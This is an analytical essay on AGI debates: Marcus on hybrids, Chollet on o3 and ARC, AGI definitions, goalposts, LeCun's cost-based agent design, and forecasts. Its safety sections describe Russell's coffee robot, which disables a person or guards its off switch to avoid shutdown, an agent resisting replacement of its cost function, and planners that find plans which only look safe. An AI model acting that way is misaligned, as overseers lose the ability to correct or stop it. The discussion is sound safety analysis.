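The critics are right about code that only passes messages back and forth, but some of the symbolic programs an agent uses do part of the problem-solving. For example, a conventional planner can solve a Sokoban puzzle for the agent, and a compiler can catch a coding error that the network missed. Marcus has a good case that such programs contribute to the result, but his essay does not show that they explain most of the improvement.

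Anthropic could separate the effects of the model and the harness by running an old and a new model in the same harness, and then the same model in an old and a new harness. The available evidence suggests that better models produced much of the gain. Claude Code came out in February 2025, but Karpathy said coding agents began to work that December, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic was also improving the harness during those months, so the timing is not conclusive.

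Marcus's interpretation is also hard to refute, because he can credit a hybrid's successes to the symbols and blame its failures on the network. He has recommended such hybrids for 25 years, so he did not invent the position after the fact. But for Claude Code to count as evidence for him, he would need to say beforehand what the network could not do without its tools. He also admits that Claude Code is far from perfect. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the approach a starting point and says he wants a general system that can work out what each new task requires.

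If Marcus is right about Claude Code, the move away from pure LLMs that he wanted has already happened, inside one of the companies he criticised. In that case, his criticism of pure LLMs gives no reason to expect a long delay before more capable agents arrive.

### Was o3 a new kind of system?

Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He thought LLMs were drawing money and attention away from better ideas. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

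In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" and said that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced it. His evidence was that scores on the test had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

In Chollet's account, an LLM stores millions of small programs absorbed from human text, and a prompt makes it fetch and apply one. This can produce great skill at familiar tasks, but a new task requires the system to combine old programs into a new one. He speculated that o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging which were promising.

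He also listed two differences between o3 and the kind of program search he had recommended. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, so it could not run them to see whether they worked. It also depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, so it could not teach itself as AlphaZero had.

Others did not see o1 and o3 as a new kind of system. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 came from scaling up that RL further, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought both models could be single language models generating one token at a time.

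ARC Prize's own figures fit their account at least as well as Chollet's. He explained the tens of millions of tokens per task by a search through an enormous number of paths. But in the expensive setting o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task, and on the private tasks each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens:

5.7 billion tokens ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 attempts) ≈ 56,000.

The cheaper setting, with six attempts per task, averages the same amount of text per attempt. A model could write that much in one long chain of thought, so repeated attempts may explain the total without any search. The figures do not rule out a search, and OpenAI did not publish the method.

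If McAleese is right, Chollet was wrong that o3's success "proves that architecture is everything", because the architecture stayed the same and the training changed. Chollet's narrower point, that OpenAI could not have matched o3's results by making GPT-4 bigger, would still hold. If o3 really was a new kind of system, an LLM company built it within months of Chollet's complaint that LLM companies were delaying progress.

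Chollet's later statements have been mixed. He had expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, but The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that it barely reached 1–2%. The o3 that OpenAI released was not the version that had set the record. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models got lost in its games because they rely on "memorization and retrieval". He had earlier made a similar criticism of LLMs, but wrote in 2024 that the o-series had fixed that weakness. After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

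### Definitions of general intelligence

The meaning of "general" varies as much as that of "paradigm". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complained that the term "AGI" acts as a "constantly moving goalpost" and tried to fix its meaning. The paper's 33 authors include both Bengio and Marcus. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted tests from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and weighted ten abilities equally.

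| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

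The zeros for storing memories agree with Patel's and Sutton's complaint that LLMs do not learn from experience. The total hides how serious this is, because a model with no lasting memory could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually has trouble functioning in general, and it recalculates the scores with different exponents p. The usual form of such an average is

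AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p),

where each x is the score on one ability as a fraction of its maximum. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, GPT-4 falls from 27% to about 15% and GPT-5 from 57% to about 49%. As p approaches zero, any model with a zero on one ability scores zero overall. The test results are the same in each case, so the distance to AGI depends partly on a decision about how much a strength can make up for a weakness.

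Other definitions of AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well and how broadly a system performs, Chollet measures how efficiently it learns, and economic definitions depend on whether it can replace workers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened the case against the claim under Chollet's definition, but his finding that the same system can meet one definition and fail another still holds.

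He also recommends asking who wrote a definition and who gains from the result of applying it, a useful question about the claims made for Astra. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, announced that AGI had arrived.

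### Who has moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts accuse skeptics of inventing a harder test whenever a model passes the last one. ARC Prize is the obvious example, since it is planning successors to its third test, ARC-AGI-3. Five months before Astra's result, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as an alarm for AGI. After Astra nearly saturated it, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

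But ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and in 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion makes new tests part of the method, but an ingenious designer might always find one more such task. The time models take to do well on each test is more informative. They needed about five years on the first ARC test, eleven months on the second and less than six months on the third.

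Enthusiasts have also changed their claims about scaling. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, announced in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and that everything was now about scale. By late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was warning that scaling laws are only empirical observations and describing the computation a model uses while answering as the next thing to scale. Marcus is not neutral in this argument, and de Freitas's list of remaining work included safety and efficiency as well as size. Still, companies that now credit reinforcement learning and better harnesses have conceded that larger pretraining runs were not enough.

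Some enthusiasts have also loosened the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, finds no public evidence that Astra meets that definition, and interprets Brockman's remark as a claim about the start of an era. Huang's position is harder to follow because, according to Semafor, he had already declared AGI's arrival by April, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If so, Astra cannot have marked the arrival of AGI.

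### When changing a test is fair

A skeptic may fairly replace a test after showing that a system passed it without the ability it was meant to measure. Kambhampati's group did this in 2023 by renaming the actions in Blocksworld. GPT-4's score fell sharply, which suggested that it had been relying on familiar wording. ARC Prize had similar grounds for discounting a hand-built harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game but scored nothing on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built its harness. Chollet believes that OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on training aimed at ARC-AGI-2, according to a post in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* that quotes him, but this is weaker grounds because it does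 not show how the model solved the puzzles.

Probability theory explains why a skeptic cannot simply ignore a pass. Suppose she is 80% confident that agents lack some ability, and thinks they have a 30% chance of passing a test of it. If a failure would raise her confidence to 90%, a pass must lower it to about 57%, because her present confidence has to equal the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances:

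0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 57% ≈ 80%.

If a pass would leave her at 80%, a failure should leave her there too, and she should not cite failures as evidence.

A fair disputant on either side could follow this rule:

1. Before the test, state the ability it measures, the score that counts as a pass, and the systems it covers, including whether they may use tools.
2. After a pass, accept that those systems have the ability within the range tested, or give evidence that they passed without it.
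3. After a failure, accept that they lack it in that range, or give evidence that something else caused the failure.
4. Add new tests for other abilities freely, but keep counting the old results.

Enthusiasts met the third condition when they showed that some of the river crossings in Apple's puzzle study were impossible. LeCun's prediction that no LLM would learn from text that objects move with a table failed, and under the rule he should either count that against his view or show that GPT-4 answered without that knowledge. Chollet followed the rule reasonably well when he moved his forecast to an earlier date. Marcus agreed on a list of ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he cannot easily change that standard. In September he thought Astra might complete one or two of the tasks.

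The rule does not help with objections that come without a test. In 2022 Marcus complained that benchmarks did not capture "genuine comprehension". He may have been right, but no result can count for or against his objection unless someone says what a system with genuine comprehension could do that others cannot. Such an objection also cannot show that an agent is safe, because an agent's ability to break into a computer does not depend on whether its comprehension is genuine.

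## Whether safe design can wait for the next architecture

Skeptics who expect a new architecture usually also expect its engineers to make it safe when it arrives. LeCun has said the most about how they could do this. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that chooses its actions by minimising a cost function, and he has since argued that developers can write safety rules into that function. He claims both that such a machine would be safe by design and that detailed work on its safety has to wait until engineers know more about how to build it.

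### Six modules and a cost

LeCun's agent has six modules. The perception module estimates the state of the world from sensor signals, keeping only what the task needs. The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts how the state would change after an imagined action. The cost module gives each state a number that LeCun compares to discomfort, and the actor searches for a sequence of actions that keeps this number low. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules for the task.

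LeCun wants the world model to be a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the family to which V-JEPA 2 belongs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that encoders turn one stretch of video and the next into abstract descriptions, and a predictor learns to predict the second description from the first. The encoders can leave out whatever nobody could forecast, like the direction in which LeCun's pen falls. Descriptions would be easiest to predict if they were all the same, so the training also rewards them for keeping as much information as possible about the video. An extra input, z, covers real uncertainty. If another car may or may not stop at a junction, different values of z should produce the different outcomes.

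The cost has a fixed part and a learned part. Engineers write the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which might be high when the battery is low or, in one of LeCun's examples, when the agent is "wielding dangerous tools". The learned part, the critic, estimates how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later, so the agent doesn't have to simulate every plan far into the future. Each part is a weighted sum:

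C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s),

where the ICᵢ are fixed terms, the TCⱼ are learned terms, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. To plan, the actor looks for the actions a₀, …, a_T₋₁ that

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

The agent carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

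### A knife in the kitchen

A guardrail in this design is an extra cost, Gₖ, that engineers fix in advance. It is zero while the agent keeps a rule and positive when it breaks one. The planner then minimises

Σₜ [C(sₜ) + Σₖ λₖ Gₖ(sₜ)],

where λₖ sets how much breaking rule k costs.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a knife to a counter, and a child is standing near the direct route. Each second of travel adds 1 to a route's penalty, and the guardrail adds 20 × (1 − d) if the blade's closest distance to a person, d, is less than one metre. The direct route takes six seconds and passes 0.3 metres from the child, so its penalty is 6 + 20 × 0.7 = 20. A detour takes ten seconds and stays two metres away, so its penalty is 10. The robot takes the detour, even if nobody trained it in that kitchen or with that child.

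In a talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun described systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". An LLM learns caution from training examples, so an unusual request may get around it. LeCun's agent is attractive because it would check every plan against its guardrails. He told TIME's *Yann LeCun* that hard-wired objectives would make such a system unable, "by construction", to produce an output that breaks them.

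A cost alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will never carry a knife past a child, because a more urgent cost can outweigh it. If a pot is boiling over and each second of delay costs 5, the direct route costs 30 + 14 = 44 and the detour costs 50, so the robot carries the knife past the child. To rule this out, engineers would have to reject every plan with Gₖ above zero, whatever its benefits. They would then have to decide what the robot does when every available plan, including standing still, breaks some rule.

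The configurator is another weak point, because it can change the weights on the fixed terms. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun mentions guardrail terms without saying what they are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. If it can set the knife rule's weight to zero, the robot can ignore the rule. Engineers could put guardrails beyond the configurator's reach, but the rule would still cover only the situations they had thought of. For example, a rule that measures distance only while the robot is carrying the knife would not stop it from leaving the knife on a low table.

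### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online thread in which Russell disagreed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive and gain power, because both help it reach the goal.

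Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person will switch the robot off with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button first. It therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or any hostility.

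LeCun replied that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguard terms, and compared them to people who build cars without brakes. He is right about Russell's toy problem. If the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is p, and pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p. With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 2% of the coffee's value is enough.

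But the penalty discourages only one way of staying switched on. Zador argued that killing people is rarely the best solution, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. That plan would avoid the penalty, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Engineers could add a second penalty for guarding the switch and a third for making a copy elsewhere. The argument is therefore about whether engineers can rule out such workarounds before a capable planner finds one.

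LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee arrives, which is true of errands but not of open-ended jobs such as running a power grid. He thought instrumental drives were much weaker than hard-wired ones, because orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate. He expected that a specialised machine could always defeat a rogue general one with similar computing power. Bengio inferred that Russell would worry about the specialised machine because it is armed and might also have a badly chosen objective.

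In the debate, LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a capable company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as ordinary correction. He suggested they could agree that designers must be able to change an objective because nobody can foresee all its effects. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave people less time to react.

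LeCun's 2022 design makes his side of this debate harder to defend. In 2019 he said that no existing system was really autonomous, because each one trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. The 2022 agent searches for ways to lower its cost every time it acts, so Russell's argument applies to it more directly. LeCun had also said that machines would be easier to control than people because engineers can rewrite their objectives. In the 2022 paper, however, he says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, even to outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers might lock the cost while the agent runs and replace it between versions, but an agent that could foresee the replacement would have the same reason to prevent it as Russell's robot has to stop people from switching it off.

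### Rules about people

The knife rule is easy to write because distance is a physical quantity, but a rule against deceiving or frightening people is much harder. LeCun suggests that an agent could find people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to turn this suggestion into code.

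Byrnes considers the most obvious method, in which people watch video from the robot and rate each frame for signs of human joy, praise or pain. Developers then train a network to reproduce the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. He imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they thank it constantly, a scene that would score almost perfectly on every rating. The network may also fail in situations unlike the frames people rated, and the critic may fail on plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

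Searching for low-cost plans makes both kinds of failure more likely. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so it favours plans whose cost the networks have underestimated. Developers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes thinks the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's abstract descriptions as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the problems but would create another, since people would have to rate descriptions they can't understand. The descriptions would also change as the world model kept learning, while the intrinsic cost stayed the same. The commenter suggested making the world model learn so slowly that it changed little over any five-year period and people could keep up. Few companies would accept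 that while competitors moved faster. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture.

Byrnes also objects to the drives that LeCun lists as ordinary parts of the intrinsic cost. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to secure its own supply of electricity, and one that enjoys novelty has a reason to avoid supervisors who might give it dull work. Curiosity may be essential for learning, so developers can't simply remove it. His argument is strongest against the vague version of LeCun's proposal. It doesn't rule out a good cost function, and Byrnes takes humans as evidence that one probably exists.

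### What tests of JEPA planners have found

A planner can act unsafely because it lacks the relevant safety rule, or because its world model failed to predict that an action would break the rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against confusing these failures, since fixing one does not fix the other. Tests so far have mainly concerned prediction failures, and some of the results support LeCun.

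*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that steers a simulated robot through a maze. The planner improves each plan step by step to lower the predicted distance from the goal. Over the first ten of these steps, the robot's actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual error rose from 8.6 to 16.7. When the model chose among eight heavily optimised plans, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance.

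The costs in this experiment measured progress towards a goal, not danger. But a guardrail would use the same predictions, so a long search could also find plans that only look safe. Liu and colleagues got better results, with an actual error of 20.2, by generating 100 plausible plans from past experience and letting the model choose one without optimising it further. Restricting the search therefore improved performance in a maze, but a machine that has to invent something can't rely so heavily on past experience.

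In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails by having simulated vehicles park among obstacles. They used LeWorldModel, a JEPA design that LeCun and others published in March. One planner put safety into its cost function, as in the 2022 proposal, by heavily penalizing any plan that a learned predictor expected to end in a collision. This planner still broke the safety rules in 36.5% of runs with a car, 41.7% with a truck and trailer, and 12.5% with a car in a photorealistic scene. The researchers attribute these failures to prediction errors and to the use of a finite penalty, which cannot guarantee safety.

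Their full method does three more things:

1. A second network translates the world model's abstract predictions into physical positions.
2. The researchers compare predicted and actual motion in 1,000 test runs and widen the predicted path by a margin. The margin should contain the whole real path at least 95% of the time.
3. The planner keeps a stretch of a plan only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards, wherever it is within the margin.

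With these changes, the vehicles parked successfully in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of runs and broke no safety rule in 288 trials. A large pretrained robot model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same kind of data parked the car every time in repeated training episodes, but in new car-parking scenarios it succeeded in only 15.6% of runs and was unsafe in 77.1%. This supports LeCun's view that explicit checks on plans can work better than fine-tuning.

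The result is less reassuring for a kitchen robot. With no violations in 288 trials, the true violation rate could still be about 1%, which is too high for a robot that carries knives every day. The 95% guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the test runs, and it does not cover mistakes in mapping the obstacles. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, but children move around. Stopping is a good fallback for a parked car, but it cannot undo a payment that an agent has already sent.

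Similar checks have had mixed results with LLM agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the strictest use of predictions sometimes reduced how many tasks the agents completed and required much more computation.

### Two other designs

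Bengio has changed his emphasis since he moderated the 2019 debate. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reports that he told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. In 2025, he and colleagues described Scientist AI, a design with two parts. One would generate theories that explain the data and the other would use them to answer questions, but neither would choose actions in the world.

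A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for a separate agent by averaging over competing theories to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the child will stand still and face a 0.1% risk of injury, and another, with a probability of 10%, is that she will run to the robot and face a 20% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, whereas a planner that used only the likelier theory would estimate 0.1%. LeCun's variable z is also meant to represent several futures. The main difference is that Bengio's predictor has no cost function to minimise, so it would have no incentive to make a plan look safe. Somebody still has to define harm and choose how much risk to accept.

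*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio and Russell co-wrote with others, proposes proving mathematically that an AI system will meet a precise specification of acceptable outcomes. The approach uses a world model and a verifier that checks the proof. The proof holds only relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out the fact that children run, a valid proof could allow an unsafe plan. People would need to inspect the model, which is difficult if a network has learned it from video. The approach therefore suits chips or power grids, for which engineers have reliable equations, much better than households.

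All three designs need an accurate world model and a good description of what to avoid. Work on either would help whichever design succeeds, which is one reason not to wait for the final architecture.

### What the jet engine analogy shows about timing

LeCun says it is too early to ask how to make human-level AI safe. In remarks that 21st Century Chronicle reported, he compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In a post that *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes, he made the same comparison using 1920 and described safety as "a process of iterative refinement".

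The history partly supports LeCun. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a Comet's cabin in a water tank until it failed, a test that needed a real aircraft. But engineers already understood fatigue from nineteenth-century studies of railway axles. LeCun's choice of 1930 is also awkward, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January. Engineers could have started asking about the hazards of Whittle's design then, and researchers can do the same now with the design in LeCun's 2022 paper.

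LeCun has used the same comparison against regulation. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. But the United States passed a law in 1926 that provided for certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, so the industry already had inspectors and investigators when the first jet flew 13 years later.

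Iterative refinement also works only if people survive each failure and can correct it. In a note on LeCun's aviation comparison, TIME's editors wrote that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's safety record. Authorities could ground the Comet, but they might not be able to shut down an agent that had secured its own computers. LeCun's analogy works well for ordinary robots, but it assumes that the case Russell worries about won't arise.

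Some of the work has to wait. Until the components exist, researchers can't measure a world model's errors, find out whether a particular critic will misjudge unfamiliar plans, or test whether a capable planner will resist changes to its cost function. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that it had not yet decided how to train the critic or build the configurator. There will be time for this work if weak versions of the agent appear years before strong ones, but there may be almost none if Byrnes is right that the last steps could be sudden.

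Other work can begin now. Researchers can test proposed cost functions in simulations where the planner uses the simulator as its world model. The planner's predictions would then be perfect, so any harm would come from the cost function. They can also develop methods like Kim and colleagues' safety margins, which treat the world model as a finished component and could be recalibrated for a better one. Byrnes thinks researchers already have the information they need to start on the intrinsic cost, and that this work should come first because nobody knows how long it will take. If the rest of the architecture is ready before the intrinsic cost, people will know how to build capable agents that don't care about human welfare before they know how to build ones that do. LeCun's preference for open release would make that order more dangerous.

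LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far published more about prediction than about guardrails. It says it wants systems that are "controllable and safe", but LeCun has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch report, describes AMI Labs as a leading example of this secrecy.

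The most relevant result comes from a May paper by LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that they proved that a JEPA recovers the true variables behind its data, such as an object's position and speed, under certain conditions. The variables have to follow a bell curve, and the data has to cover the possible states roughly evenly. Under these conditions, planning with the learned model gives the same actions as planning with the true state. With a simulated robot arm, recovery was nearly perfect (R² of about 0.95) when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal.

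A guardrail for a household robot has to predict accidents, but the robot's world model would be least accurate about them because, like the taxi networks trained on efficient routes, the robot would rarely see things go wrong. That makes the guardrail harder to build. Engineers could add simulated accidents to the training data, and they could start building those simulations before the new architecture is ready.

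## Observations that would support or undercut the skeptics

An observation can shift the argument between the skeptics and their critics only if the two sides expected it with different probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the skeptics are right) / P(observation if the critics are right).

Suppose the skeptical view gives some outcome a 10% chance by a certain date and the rival view gives it 60%. If the outcome occurs, a reader who began with even odds should move to six to one against the skeptical view, which lowers its probability from 50% to 14%. If the date passes without the outcome, the probability rises to 69%. A reader who began 90% sure of the skeptical view would still be 60% sure after the outcome occurred, so one result is rarely decisive. Two such outcomes would move a reader from even odds to 36 to one against the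 skeptical view, but only if they were independent. Two mathematics benchmarks solved by the same model, for example, are close to a single observation.

A forecast also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman expecting AGI "within the next couple years" and Marcus replying that he has heard such promises for a quarter of a century. Marcus's complaint is fair, but a claim that LLMs will never reach AGI is equally hard to refute.

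The scoring rules also have to be fixed beforehand. A forecast about AI-written code, for example, has to specify whose code counts and who measures it. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss. Yet the head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), while Anthropic's figure for May was just over 80%. Both figures cover only Anthropic.

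### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most carefully specified commitment is a bet between Marcus and Brundage, published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both promised to donate these sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

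- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
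- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least two of the last four. Converting proofs looks the easiest, so he probably also needs AI to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the bettors limited it to papers that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. The task is still strict, because an AI must convert all 20 test papers. A system that can convert 95% of such papers would pass 36% of the time.

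A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. They may count a task that nobody has attempted if an AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

At these stakes, Brundage can expect to make money only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030, so the doubt was mostly about the hardest tasks and the deadline.

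On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks, though he thought Astra might manage one or two. The game task is the strongest candidate, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, although, unlike in many video games, nothing in those games moves until the player acts.

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes in their bet would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A win for Marcus would be much weaker evidence about danger, because a system could fail to write good screenplays and still be able to hack into companies. The bet also leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which LeCun considers the hardest.

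### LeCun's dates

LeCun has made several dated forecasts, but there is no agreed way to score them. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, or between early 2028 and early 2030. According to the transcript, the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he also said that LLMs cannot understand the physical world, keep a persistent memory, reason, or plan in complex ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more planning problems than a conventional planner, which undercuts his claim about planning. His claim about memory has held up much better.

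LeCun gave a nearer date in a May 2026 podcast, predicting that the industry would recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* adds his caveat that a solution need not exist by then. A survey would be a poor test of this prediction, because 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey already doubted in early 2025 that scaling would be enough. A better test would be whether the leading laboratories move most of their training budgets to a different kind of system. His other forecast this year, that LLMs will be largely obsolete within five years, needs a similar test, because companies might go on selling LLMs as the language component of larger systems, a role he already expects them to have.

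Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of the same podcast, reports a promise of demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, or between May and November 2027. Demonstrations alone would be weak evidence, since his critics also expect a company with a billion dollars to produce some. Results on a test that neither side designed would be stronger evidence. The best-known result so far comes from LeWorldModel, the small JEPA from March, which succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as pushing a block into position and planned up to about 50 times faster than earlier methods.

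In Seoul in October, LeCun repeated his examples of a robot that does housework without training and a car that drives itself anywhere, 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Either would be easy to recognise. But he expects world models to make both possible eventually, so their arrival would refute him only if an LLM-based system did one of these tasks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

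Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, on which he sits. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which needs only one more doubling in the eight months after April. He underestimated progress on FrontierMath, where he expected 32% by the end of 2026 but AI reached 94% by September. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, put a 90% probability on agents succeeding at eight-hour software tasks half the time by the end of March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level more than a year early.

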